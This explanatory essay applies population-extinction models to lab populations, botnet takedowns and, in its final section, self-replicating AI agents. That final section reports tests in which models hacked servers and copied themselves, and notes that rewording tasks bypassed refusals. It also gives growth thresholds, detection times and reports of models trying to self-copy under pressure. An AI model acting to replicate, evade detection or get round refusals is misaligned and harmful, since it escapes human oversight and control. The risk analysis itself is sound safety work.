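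Habitat size is thus an imperfect stand-in for K. If a larger container also lets animals reproduce faster, T may rise steeply even though the extra individuals contribute little to the rise. With only two habitat sizes, the experiment could show that T depends on size but not which law it follows, since both curves can pass through any two points.

Earlier tests of whether larger initial populations last longer had given mixed results. *Experimental demonstration of a two-phase population extinction hazard* offers an explanation based on two further experiments with water fleas. In one, the risk of extinction at first depended mainly on how many animals had founded the population, but this effect gradually faded. In the other, only habitat size had a clear effect. The combined data suggested a rapid early phase, in which the number of founders can matter a great deal, followed by a long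 phase in which only habitat size matters.

This agrees with the theory for small founding groups, in which extra founders reduce the early risk of extinction and a larger K protects the populations that survive the early period. If most populations survive that period, an experiment that varies only the number of founders may find little effect on the average time to extinction.

In a second experiment, Drake and Griffen compared rows of equally good patches with arrangements that mixed rich and poor patches. In their preliminary results, whether patches differed in quality predicted persistence better than total habitat size, the number of subdivisions or the rate of migration. *Experimental demonstration of accelerated extinction in source-sink metapopulations* also reports earlier extinction when food was unevenly distributed. With equally good patches, populations lasted longest when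 the habitat was moderately subdivided, contrary to most theory.

The benefit of spreading a population out usually depends on its parts having bad periods at different times. But in *Environment, but not migration rate, influences extinction risk in experimental metapopulations*, time to extinction depended on population size and the strength of fluctuations, not on whether the parts rose and fell together. Such experiments can detect large effects of population size and food more easily than smaller effects of the parts rising and falling together.

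### Variable food

Drake and Lodge tested the effect of environmental noise by varying the food supply of 281 water flea populations for 104 days. Each population received the same average amount of algae per day. One group received a constant daily amount. In the second group, the standard deviation of the daily amount equalled the average, and in the third it was twice the average. Their original analysis found that the variation in food had no significant effect on the chance of extinction (p = 0.088).

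In *Density-Dependent Demographic Variation Determines Extinction Rate of Experimental Populations*, Drake (2005) reanalyzed the data by fitting growth models to half of the populations and using them to predict extinctions in the other half. In that second half, 48% of the populations with constant or moderately variable food died out, compared with 70% (33 of 47) of those with highly variable food. If extinction times were exponentially distributed, these shares would imply a T of roughly 160 days for the first group and 86 days for the highly variable group.

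This time the difference was significant (p = 0.013). But Drake combined the first two groups after seeing that their extinction rates were similar, and choosing groups this way makes a difference look more certain than it is. The experiment gives moderate evidence that strong fluctuations hasten extinction. It doesn't test how T depends on K, because food variation was the only treatment.

In Drake's water fleas, V₁, the variance from individual luck, was much larger when few animals were present, whereas standard formulas assume it is the same at every population size. When Drake's model included this change, it accurately predicted extinctions for the constant and moderately variable food treatments combined. Holding V₁ constant led to far too few predicted extinctions under every treatment. Populations reduced to a few members by bad periods may therefore be more fragile than the standard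 formulas suggest.

Populations with highly variable food were harder to model. Adding environmental noise improved the prediction, but the model still gave only a 3.3% chance of 33 or more extinctions. The estimated strength of the noise did not differ significantly from zero, even though the researchers had created the noise themselves. One possible reason is that the food supply changed daily while a generation lasted about a week, so good and bad days partly cancelled out.

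Ferguson and Ponciano (2012), in *Modeling extinction in experimental populations of Daphnia*, found that models with both individual and environmental noise predicted water-flea extinctions better than models with only one. *Extinction hazards in experimental Daphnia magna populations* reports a 170-day experiment, run in two blocks, on populations with one, two, three or six genotypes. Variable food hastened extinction in one block but reduced the risk in the other.

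Competitors can also change the effect of environmental variation. *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction* describes a test with 240 populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila pallidifrons* under rising temperatures. Some populations also faced a competing species, random temperature swings, or both. Those that faced neither lasted about 1.7 generations longer than the rest. Either one alone shortened survival, but the two together did not detectably shorten it further. The rising temperature was already driving these populations to extinction, so they show how variation affects a declining population. Theory predicts that large numbers give such a population little protection.

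*A review of extinction in experimental populations* found that interactions between species often altered or even reversed the effect of environmental factors. The theories behind the scaling laws mostly describe a single isolated species, so even a clear laboratory result for one species may not hold in a lake with competitors and predators.

### Individual differences mistaken for environmental noise

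The exponential law depends on the rule that fluctuations from individual luck, as a share of population size, are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of individuals. *Experimental support of the scaling rule for demographic stochasticity* describes a test with flour beetles in habitats of 20 and 60 grams. If the larger habitat holds three times as many beetles, the rule predicts relative fluctuations about 58% as large. The populations also fluctuated chaotically for reasons unrelated to chance. This pattern was clearer in the larger habitat, where individual luck obscured it less.

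For most species, researchers have only a series of population counts and must infer how much of the variation comes from individual luck. Melbourne describes a common method, which assumes that individual luck follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model of independent chance events in which the variance equals the average. Researchers then attribute any variation beyond that to the environment.

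This method works only if all individuals have the same prospects. Some animals are larger, healthier or better placed and leave more offspring. The sex ratio also varies by chance, and only females give birth. When male and female offspring are equally likely, the demographic variance of the whole population is often twice that of the females alone. The Poisson assumption leaves out this variation, so its effects are wrongly counted as the effects of good and bad years.

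*Extinction risk depends strongly on factors contributing to stochasticity* (2008), by Brett Melbourne and Alan Hastings, divides chance into four sources: individual births and deaths, changes in the environment, the sex of individuals, and differences in individuals' chances of surviving and reproducing. They built models with different combinations of these sources and applied them to laboratory populations of flour beetles. The simpler models treated variation that came from individuals as environmental, and so underestimated the risk of extinction.

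A calculation with Lande's method shows how the error arises. Suppose that a population has an average growth rate of 0.1 and a V₁ of 2, and that its environment is steady. When it has 50 members, its growth rate has a variance of 2/50, or 0.04. A researcher who assumes that V₁ is 1 would expect a variance of only 0.02 and would assign the other 0.02 to the environment. Both descriptions match the fluctuations at 50 individuals, but they lead to different extinction times:

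| Carrying capacity, K | True T (all variation from individuals) | Estimated T (half assigned to the environment) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 80 |
| 50 | 340 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 22,500 | 32,700 |
| 200 | 230 million | 2.6 million |

At K = 50, the mistaken model predicts that the population will last 3.6 times as long as it really does. As the population shrinks, its fluctuations grow faster than the model predicts, because individual luck averages out less among a few survivors. At K = 200, the model instead makes the population look far too fragile, because true environmental noise would still affect a large population strongly.

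The mistake also makes time to extinction appear to grow as a power of population size, when it actually grows exponentially with a smaller exponent. Small populations then look safer than they are, while a large population's size seems to protect it less than it does.

Hance (2008) reports in *New math shows that threat of extinction is underestimated globally* that Melbourne and Hastings' model predicted extinction up to 100 times sooner for some species. That figure compares the predictions of two models and was not observed in wild populations. In a press release from CU Boulder (2008), Melbourne's university, the two researchers argued that the effect would be larger in nature, where individuals differ more than laboratory beetles do. Melbourne considered marine fish stocks especially easy to misjudge, because biologists can usually measure only their abundance and its fluctuations.

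Other simplifications make models overestimate extinction risk instead. *Wobbling to extinction* (2009) notes that a simple model of exponential growth with random fluctuations tends to do this when researchers fit it to abundance records. A good fit to past population sizes is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts extinction correctly.

### The spread of extinction times

If a population has settled near its carrying capacity, theory predicts that its remaining time to extinction follows an exponential distribution. In *Extinction times in experimental populations* (2006), Drake tested this with the 281 water-flea populations. The times clustered much more tightly around their most common value than theory predicts for populations with a limit on their size, and the longest times did not fit an exponential distribution either. But nearly half the populations were still alive after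 104 days, so the data covered early extinctions much better than late ones.

*Tail probabilities of extinction time in a large number of experimental populations* describes a later and much longer experiment on 1,076 populations of another water flea, *Daphnia pulicaria*. Each population started with either three or 18 animals (Drake 2016, *Supplement 1. Raw data in comma-separated format*). The first died out after one day and the last after 1,239. A power-law distribution fitted the extinction times better than an exponential one, which means that far more populations lasted an exceptionally long time than theory predicts.

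This power law describes the spread of extinction times among populations in one experiment. It doesn't show how the average extinction time T depends on carrying capacity K, which is the relationship the scaling law describes.

Extinction times can have a long tail when populations differ in how secure they are. Suppose half of them last 20 days on average and the other half 500, with exponentially distributed extinction times in each half. The average across all populations is 260 days. If extinction times followed a single exponential distribution with that average, 32% of populations would die out within 100 days and 2% would survive past 1,000. In the mixed group, 59% die out within 100 days and 7% survive past 1,000. The vulnerable populations tend to die out early, so secure ones make up a growing share of the survivors. The average risk of extinction among survivors therefore falls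 over time, even though no population becomes safer.

Differences in founding numbers, water quality or the animals themselves could all produce such a mixture.

Bacteria under antibiotics gave a result closer to the standard theory. *Antibiotic-induced population fluctuations and stochastic clearance of bacteria* tracked about 150 tiny colonies at a drug concentration 20% above the level that normally stops growth. All the colonies died out, at widely varying times, and the number of surviving colonies fell exponentially. But the drug pushed these colonies into decline, so they don't show how long a population lasts when it can recover from losses.

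### Habitat size in microbes

Microbes are small enough for researchers to keep many populations at once, and recent experiments confirm that extinction is more common in smaller habitats. In *Extinction drives a discontinuous temporal pattern of species–area relationships* (2023), researchers followed communities of microbes in containers of different volumes for 60 days. When larger containers held more kinds of microbe than smaller ones, they almost always had lower extinction rates too.

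Liu and Zhang (2025), in *More extinction driven by the Red Queen in smaller habitats*, studied bacteria and the viruses that infect them. Each must keep evolving to match the other, and the viruses usually have less genetic variation. They expected larger populations to reduce this disadvantage and smaller habitats to cause more extinctions, the result stated in the title. A larger habitat can thus protect a population by giving it more chances to adapt, which the basic scaling laws leave out.

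*Resist or perish* (2020) models microbes that periodically encounter an antimicrobial drug. With a larger carrying capacity, it takes a higher drug concentration to make extinction likely. The result depends on whether the drug kills cells or only stops them from dividing, and on how long each exposure lasts. None of these three studies tested whether T grows exponentially with K or as a power of K.

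### Records from the wild

Field records seldom continue until the last individual has died. *Wobbling to extinction* explains that the last few animals are very hard to find, so biologists struggle to confirm when a population has disappeared. They also need long records to identify why a population fluctuates. According to Melbourne, separating individual luck from environmental noise typically takes 20 or more counts, or at least two decades if the species is counted once a year.

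Small, short-lived populations are easier to follow. On islands near the Tvärminne Zoological Station in Finland, water fleas live in pools that often dry out or change. *Extinction hazards in experimental Daphnia magna populations* cites field research by Pajunen and Pajunen, who found that nearly half of the populations less than a year old died out, in each of three species. They suggested that conditions may change quickly after water fleas colonize a pool, or that a few founders may bring too little genetic diversity. The record doesn't show whether these new populations died out because of bad luck among the founders or a change in the whole pool.

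On islands, researchers can also observe the same species going extinct repeatedly, because immigrants start new populations. Schoener, Clobert and colleagues (2003), in *Life History Models Of Extinction*, compared extinction models with records of spiders on islands. They concluded that a precise model has to include the species' life history, such as the timing of reproduction, because life history changes the effects of each kind of chance. Two species with the same K and the same average growth rate may therefore have different extinction times.

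Studies disagree about how a population's past variability relates to its extinction risk, according to *How Is Extinction Risk Related to Population-Size Variability over Time?* (Legendre, Schoener and colleagues, 2008). One reason may be that the same swings in population size are much less dangerous for a species that grows back quickly. Immigration also makes the records harder to interpret, because new arrivals can rescue a population that would otherwise have died out.

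After people destroy part of a habitat, the remaining area often holds more species than it can support in the long run. Biologists call this surplus an extinction debt and measure how long it takes for half of the surplus species to disappear. Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups*, note that researchers disagree about how fast these species disappear and what determines the speed. Records of these losses cover larger areas and longer periods than any laboratory experiment. But they combine species with different growth rates and carrying capacities, so they cannot show how T would change if a single species had more room.

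## Criminal computer networks after takedowns

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that criminals direct through control servers. Police and technology companies regularly take botnets down by cutting off those servers, deleting the malicious program from the computers, or both. The criminals lose many machines on the same day, so takedowns are the closest existing record of how copies of a program fare when a shock hits many of them at once.

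As in the catastrophe model, ε = −ln(1 − share lost) measures the size of a loss. ε is 0.69 for a 50% loss and 2.3 for a 90% loss. A network has made up for a loss if it returns to its old size before the next takedown.

### Spam after McColo

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included the operators of several botnets. According to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), the botnets controlled from servers at McColo sent more than 75% of the world's spam. On 11 November 2008, the companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off, and spam fell immediately.

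Estimates of the fall in spam ranged from 5% to 90%, or an ε of 0.05 to 2.3. The spam-tracking organization Spamhaus recorded a drop of about 60% in attempted deliveries, for an ε of 0.92. It suspected that the lowest estimates came from mail systems that counted spam only after blocklists had stopped much of it. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) reports that Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge, who studied the mail arriving at one internet provider, also found that the drop differed between recipients.

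Google's data show the recovery most clearly. Internet News' *Spammers Working to Regain Lost Ground* reports that spam initially fell by 70% (an ε of 1.2), and that by mid-January it had risen to 156% of its level on the day after the shutdown. Spam was therefore at about 47% of its old level after nine weeks. Hines (2009), in *Google: Spam Keeps on Trucking*, reports that it then grew by an average of 1.2% a day in the first quarter of 2009. At that rate, it would have reached its old level around 20 March, which matches Google's finding that it had fully recovered by the second half of March. Dark Reading's *Eleven* (2009), a press release from a German e-mail company of that name, dates the full recovery to the first week of February. These dates mean that recovery took between 12 and 19 weeks.

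These figures measure activity rather than the number of infected computers. The hijacked computers stayed infected after the disconnection, and when McColo regained its connection for a few hours, Spamhaus saw them sending spam again. Most of the recovery in the first weeks could therefore have come from operators regaining control of these computers, without infecting new ones.

Only some of the botnets recovered. Two weeks after the shutdown, eWeek's *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown* quoted an analyst who called Srizbi, once the source of half of all spam, "completely defunct" and predicted that spam would not return to its old level without it. By then, Asprox and Rustock had new control servers, and Cutwail had never stopped. Mega-D soon accounted for up to 48% of the spam that one security firm caught in its traps, according to eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback*.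 Total spam recovered because other botnets replaced the missing spam, much as competitors may fill the space left by a vanished species.

*Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found fewer spammers after the shutdown, even though the total volume of spam had returned to its old level. The number of spammers fell in 87% of the regions that sent spam.

### Emotet's ten months of silence

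The operators of Emotet infected computers through spam e-mails and sold other criminals access to them. Check Point's *MALWARE SPOTLIGHT* estimates that Emotet infected more than 1.5 million computers. In January 2021, police forces from several countries seized its control servers. According to ThreatDown's *TrickBot helps Emotet come back from the dead*, they also sent infected computers an update that would delete Emotet on a set date. Unlike the McColo shutdown, which left infections in place, this operation was designed to remove them.

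If the update removed 99% of the infections, ε was 4.6 and about 15,000 computers remained infected. If it removed 99.9%, ε was 6.9 and about 1,500 remained. In either case, the remaining computers had lost the servers that sent them commands.

Emotet then disappeared for ten months. This was weak evidence of extinction, because the botnet had gone quiet before, for instance in the summer of 2019 (Boyarchuk and colleagues, 2023). In November 2021, researchers saw new copies of Emotet arriving on computers already in another botnet, TrickBot. TrickBot had survived its own takedown, and Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues counted more than 140,000 victims since that operation. Even if all of those computers had received Emotet, the new network would have started at about 9% of the old one's size.

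When Emotet returned, it was probably much smaller than before the takedown. *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*, in The Record, reports that a group of researchers who track Emotet said it did not seem very large at first. Cisco Talos also found that it sent less spam than at its full strength. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* reports significant numbers of infections in several parts of the world by the first quarter of 2022. The same article cites researchers who attributed the return to the operators of Conti, a ransomware program, who had relied on Emotet to break into their victims' networks.

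Ecologists would call this recolonization, because the new infections came from a neighbouring network. The ten-month gap therefore shows how long Emotet's operators and their partners took to start again, rather than how fast Emotet's own survivors could multiply.

### Two blows to Lumma

Lumma steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and its developers rent it to other criminals. Microsoft counted more than 394,000 infected Windows computers over the two months up to 16 May 2025 (*Disrupting Lumma Stealer*, 2025). That month, Microsoft seized or blocked about 2,300 of Lumma's internet domains, and the US Department of Justice seized its central command structure. According to Check Point, criminals who rented Lumma began complaining on 15 May that they could no longer reach its servers.

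Observers reported very different amounts of damage. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports that the number of its customers' accounts targeted by Lumma dipped only slightly in May and returned to its usual level in June and July. ESET, a security company that took part in the operation, also saw detections climb back to roughly their old level. But it counted fewer than 9,000 detections from June to November 2025, compared with more than 60,000 in the previous six months, a drop of 86%, or an ε of about 2. At the earlier period's average rate, Lumma would have reached 9,000 detections in 27 days, so it cannot have been back at that average for more than about a month.

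Lumma suffered a second disruption on 17 September, 18 weeks after the first, apparently without police involvement. Someone claimed on a criminal forum that the operators' Telegram accounts had been stolen, and a website published their alleged names and home addresses. The number of active Lumma control domains dropped sharply that day and had recovered by 7 October, but ESET's detections remained low.

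Trend Micro found that many of Lumma's customers had moved to competing programs such as Vidar and StealC, although Lumma's activity picked up again from the week of 20 October. ESET thought Lumma's best days were probably over, but Goodin (2026), in *Once-hobbled Lumma Stealer is back with lures that are hard to resist*, reported in February that researchers saw it operating at scale again. Criminals' use of Lumma seems to have taken several months to recover, although its control domains recovered within three weeks.

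In June 2026, police and companies acted against 326 servers and 142 domains in an operation targeting StealC, one of the programs that gained from Lumma's troubles, and Amadey, which criminals often use with StealC. Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026) reports that Microsoft had linked the two programs to more than 140,000 infected computers in early May, and that the company cut off criminal control of over 18,000. By that count, the direct loss was about 13% of the machines, or an ε of 0.14. The loss of servers may have cut off many others, at least temporarily.

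Twenty weeks later, in November 2026, police removed another 102 StealC servers (Help Net Security, *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*, 2026). Martin (2026), in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*, describes these servers as a rebuilt network and says the police made no arrests. The number of servers is weak evidence of whether StealC had regained its former size, because one server can control a few infected computers or many thousands.

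### Seized attack-for-hire sites

The best measurements are of booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for a few dollars a month. These attacks flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized the domains of 48 large booters, about half of those then operating. Prosecutors charged six people in the United States, and British police arrested an 18-year-old operator. Police seized 11 more booters on 5 May 2023.

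*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracks both waves with four separate records of attacks. Two come from decoy machines that log attacks made over UDP, an internet protocol that booters often exploit. The third comes from NETSCOUT, a network security company, and the fourth from the attack counts that booters publish on their own sites. The paper also fits a model that allows for seasons and long-term trends. Such models usually work with logarithms, so the estimated drop can be read directly as an ε.

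| Record of weekly attacks | Before and after the first wave | ε from these counts | ε from the model | Model's ε for Christmas 2021 (no takedown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | 0.69 | 0.56 | −0.22 (a rise) |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks only | 100,000 to 70,000 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Booters' own counts | 55 million to 45 million | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

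Attacks fell by a statistically significant amount in all four records after the first wave. But in two of them, attacks fell by about as much at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the measured drop as an upper bound on the effect of the seizures. Even that drop lasted no more than about six weeks.

The loss is different again when measured in booters instead of attacks. The first wave removed about half of all booters, an ε of 0.69. Of the 48 removed, 25 came back under new domains, half of them within 19 hours. Within days, the lasting loss was therefore down to about a quarter of all booters, an ε of 0.27. The revived sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, which corresponds to an ε between 1.6 and 2.3. *Taking Down Booters*, the team's own summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that these sites' combined traffic had become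 trivial by the end of September 2023.

As with spam after McColo, attacks still returned to their old level, even though many of their former sources did not come back. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves of takedowns without growing much. New, smaller services made up the difference.

The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the four records. The decoy data are too noisy to exclude a large drop, but the other two records rule out a drop of more than about 10% in the attacks they cover. All 11 booters returned, compared with about half in the first wave, and nine of them had come back once before. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators, much as the vulnerable populations in a mixed group die out first.

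### Recovery times and the gaps between takedowns

The two waves were 20 weeks apart, more than three times the six weeks that attacks took to recover. Attacks grew by 0.59 on the logarithmic scale in those six weeks, and at that rate they would grow by nearly 2 in 20 weeks. Each wave would therefore have had to remove about 86% of attacks, twice the share that fell in the Hopscotch record, to keep the market from recovering fully before the next. The true figure is probably higher, because growth tends to slow as a market fills up, so the market would regrow faster at first after a deeper loss.

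Alternatively, seizures as effective as the first wave would have to come at least every six weeks. The actual gaps have been much longer. Police seized 15 booters in December 2018, but *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that many alternatives remained online. The next large seizure came four years later. After the two waves that Vu and colleagues studied, police seized 27 booters in December 2024, and The Hacker News (2026) reported the seizure of 53 domains in April 2026.

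Lumma gives a similar result by Trend Micro's measure, with its targeting back to normal within about 11 weeks and the second blow coming after 18. By ESET's count, Lumma was still far below its earlier average when the second blow came. Whether it recovered in time therefore depends on which company's data one trusts.

A campaign can also slow growth without removing anything. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that such attacks are illegal. Vu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the number of attacks on British targets stopped growing during those six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. In the extinction models, this corresponds to a temporary drop in the growth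 rate, r.

### The people outside the network

Unlike the populations in the extinction models, a botnet can return after losing every infected computer. Emotet came back because people who still had the program and their criminal partners restarted it. Its operators were like seeds buried in the soil, which can restore a plant population after every visible plant has died. A botnet is permanently extinct only when nobody is able and willing to rebuild it, and the number of infected computers is a poor predictor of when that will happen.

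Human rebuilding also changes how fast a network recovers. When survivors reproduce at a constant rate, recovering from a 99% loss takes twice as long as recovering from a 90% loss. A booter that has lost its only domain has no survivors to regrow from, but its operators can rebuild it, and half of the booters that returned were online within 19 hours. Recovery rates after takedowns therefore cannot be applied directly to programs that spread without human help, such as AI agents that set up further agents.

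Extinction is hard to define when a takedown cuts off criminals' control of infected computers but leaves the computers infected, as happened with McColo. Defenders took over the control channel of Conficker, one of the largest botnets, but according to research cited by Vu and colleagues, millions of computers were still infected years later. Whether Conficker survived depends on whether we count all infected computers or only those that criminals can use.

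Arrests and exposure affect the people who rebuild these networks. One booter operator wrote the day after the first seizures that his illegal income was risky and unsustainable, and others offered their source code for sale. But the police made arrests, seized domains and ran fake booters in the same campaign, so the data cannot separate the effects. The same problem applies to Lumma, whose alleged operators were exposed around the time their accounts were stolen.

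A botnet can be much less protected than its number of machines suggests. More than 75% of the world's spam depended on servers at one hosting company, so disconnecting that company immediately stopped infected computers worldwide from sending spam. Another 100,000 infected computers would not have protected these botnets, because they would have been cut off too. For a shock of this kind, the relevant population size is the number of independent control systems, which may be as low as one.

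These cases cannot show whether time to extinction grows exponentially with population size or as a power of it, because the networks also differed in their operators, customers and enemies.

Published accounts also overrepresent botnets that survive takedowns, because security companies and journalists write about a botnet when it comes back and have little reason to write again about one that stays down. A history based only on Emotet, Lumma and StealC would suggest that takedowns almost never eliminate their targets. The booter study largely avoids this bias because the team followed every seized site. Of the 48 sites in the first wave, 23 never came back.

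## AI agents as a population

Unlike the booters, AI agents that can set up further agents might recover from losses without people to rebuild them. To estimate how long a population of them would last, the extinction models need a definition of an individual and figures for how fast individuals add others, how fast they disappear and how many their surroundings can support. Researchers have a workable definition and some test results on copying, but hardly any data on losses or limits.

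### What counts as one agent

AI agents are hard to count because one agent can direct a dozen subordinate agents, and one computer can run several agents or only part of one. Crawley and Tanaka therefore count "units". A unit is an active AI system, with its model, tools, memory and computing budget, that can help add more such systems. A controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system. A copied model file or a newly rented server doesn't add to the population until it is used to run an agent that can take part in further attempts to add units.

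Agents might add new units by using stolen access keys to run more agents on a commercial AI service, or by breaking into computers and installing a model that anyone can download. They might also copy their own model out of the company that runs it, or recruit agents that are already running. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that spread without controlling a model. At least at first, they would send requests to a leading commercial model.

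### A growth equation without shocks

In Crawley and Tanaka's basic model, each unit tries to add others on its own:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

N is the number of units and τ is the average time an attempt takes. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ units on average. The population loses a fraction μ of its units during each interval of length τ.

Suppose an attempt takes a day, succeeds 20% of the time and adds one unit, while 10% of units disappear each day. The population then grows by 10% a day, with the same birth and death rates as in Melbourne's example. In the terms of the earlier models, the growth rate is r = (κq − μ)/τ, and a unit produces an average of R₀ = κq/μ = 2 offspring in its lifetime.

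The fraction lost, μ, is the same in every interval, so the model has no crackdowns. Crawley and Tanaka suggest that μ could depend on population size, because defenders may notice a large population more easily, but they do not let μ change over time. They also hold κ constant, so computers and access keys never run short and the population has no carrying capacity.

Although q is a probability, the equation follows only the expected population size. The population grows even from a single agent if κq exceeds μ, and shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it if κq is below μ. Once chance is included, a population founded by one agent with R₀ = 2 would die out early about half the time. The model also can't give a mean time to extinction, because it has no carrying capacity.

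### When all agents share one attempt

In the second version of the model, all N units work together on one attempt at a time, and a success adds κN units. The chance of success rises with the size of the group:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a test group of N₀ agents, and β measures how much adding agents raises that rate. The population grows if p(N) is above μ/κ and shrinks if it is below, so it has a critical size, as in a strong Allee effect. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses, and β is 0.035. The critical size is then about 463 agents.

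This number is only an illustration. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to published results for groups of one, four and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. With the other numbers unchanged, the critical size then ranges from about 90 to 1,800. Each fit rests on three data points, and the test did not involve setting up new agents. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, far more than any group in the published security tests.

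The shared attempt also adds randomness that the averaged equation leaves out. Because the whole population either gains or fails to gain together, this randomness is environmental noise, even though it comes from the agents' own activity. Suppose a success adds as many units as already exist (κ = 1), and 20% of units disappear in each interval. The population then multiplies by 1.8 after a success and by 0.8 after a failure. If 25% of attempts succeed, the expected population grows by 5% per interval, but the average logarithm of its size falls by 0.02, so a typical population shrinks by about 2% per interval.

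Positive long-run growth requires a success rate of about 27.5% instead of 20%. In the example with 463 agents, this raises the critical size to about 7,800. The effect is much weaker if the population changes in smaller steps. If a success adds only 10% more units and 2% disappear per interval, the critical size is about 615.

### Tests of self-copying

In 2025, AI models could carry out many of the steps of self-copying but not the whole process. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tests whether an AI model can obtain resources, copy a model out of its environment, install the copy on new computers and keep it running there. None of the five leading models tested posed a credible threat of self-replication. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. If the tries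 are independent, that requires a success rate of only about 7% per try.

A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, tested the whole process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told each agent to break into a particular server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the copy. Qwen models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

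| Model | Runs without a refusal | Share that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 33% |

Many runs ended in a refusal, including 77 of the 124 runs with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. That model succeeded in 19% of the runs it did not refuse, or 7% of all its runs. But refusals offer little lasting protection, because rewording the task often avoided them and further training can remove them from a downloadable model.

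In most of these runs, a copy counted as working if it answered requests. Under Crawley and Tanaka's definition, a new unit must also help add others. The variant closest to that definition also required the process to launch the next attack from the new copy. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in two of 32 such runs, or 6%, which is compatible with a true rate from 2% to 20%.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with no human help after the first instruction. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, or about 54 minutes each.

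The servers were easy targets, each with one deliberate weakness, no defences and login details that anyone who exploited the weakness could reach. In an interview quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He expected much less alarming results in a company network with even moderate monitoring.

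Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported further tests on 12 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026), models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could perform the individual steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic estimated that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

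The Mediafax article *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate* describes two experiments. In one, Anthropic ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. In the other, a model directed the spread of a second model through a virtual network and reached all eight available machines in four of five trials.

The number of machines is a poor measure of population size, because 15 of the TV boxes make up one unit. Such a unit may also be fragile. If each box has a 5% chance of going offline on a given day and the model needs all 15, the unit has only a 46% chance of surviving the day, unless it can replace lost boxes quickly.

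These success rates don't measure how often agents would try to copy themselves without being told to. Air and colleagues cite one study in which more than half of the models tested tried to do so under pressure from their assigned work. The UK AI Security Institute, which they also cite, saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although success rates on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

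### From success rates to population growth

Whether a population grows depends on the success rate and on how many attempts a unit can make before someone removes it. Air and colleagues report that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. The table uses ten days as a unit's average lifetime and treats each success as adding one unit.

| Time per attempt, including the search for a target | R₀ if 6% of attempts succeed | R₀ if 33% succeed |
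|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14 | 79 |
| 1 day | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| 1 week | 0.09 | 0.5 |

To keep R₀ above 1, a unit must make an attempt at least every 14 hours or so if 6% of attempts succeed, or every three days or so if 33% succeed.

Attempts in the tests lasted about an hour, but the agents already knew the address of a suitable target. On the open internet, they would have to find servers that are both vulnerable and equipped with powerful graphics processors (GPUs), which few servers have. Air and colleagues consider this search the likely main obstacle, but they did not test it. How quickly agents can find such servers probably matters most for population growth, and nobody has measured it.

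The lifetime of ten days is also a guess. O'Reilly argues that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after each break-in would attract attention. If detection shortened the average lifetime to one day, every R₀ in the table would fall by a factor of ten. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine in AI computing, and that their agents used varied methods and settings, which makes the copies harder to recognize. The risk of detection probably depends on the target, because a transfer of this size would be ordinary in an AI laboratory but conspicuous in a small firm.

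### A forecast of 100,000 agents

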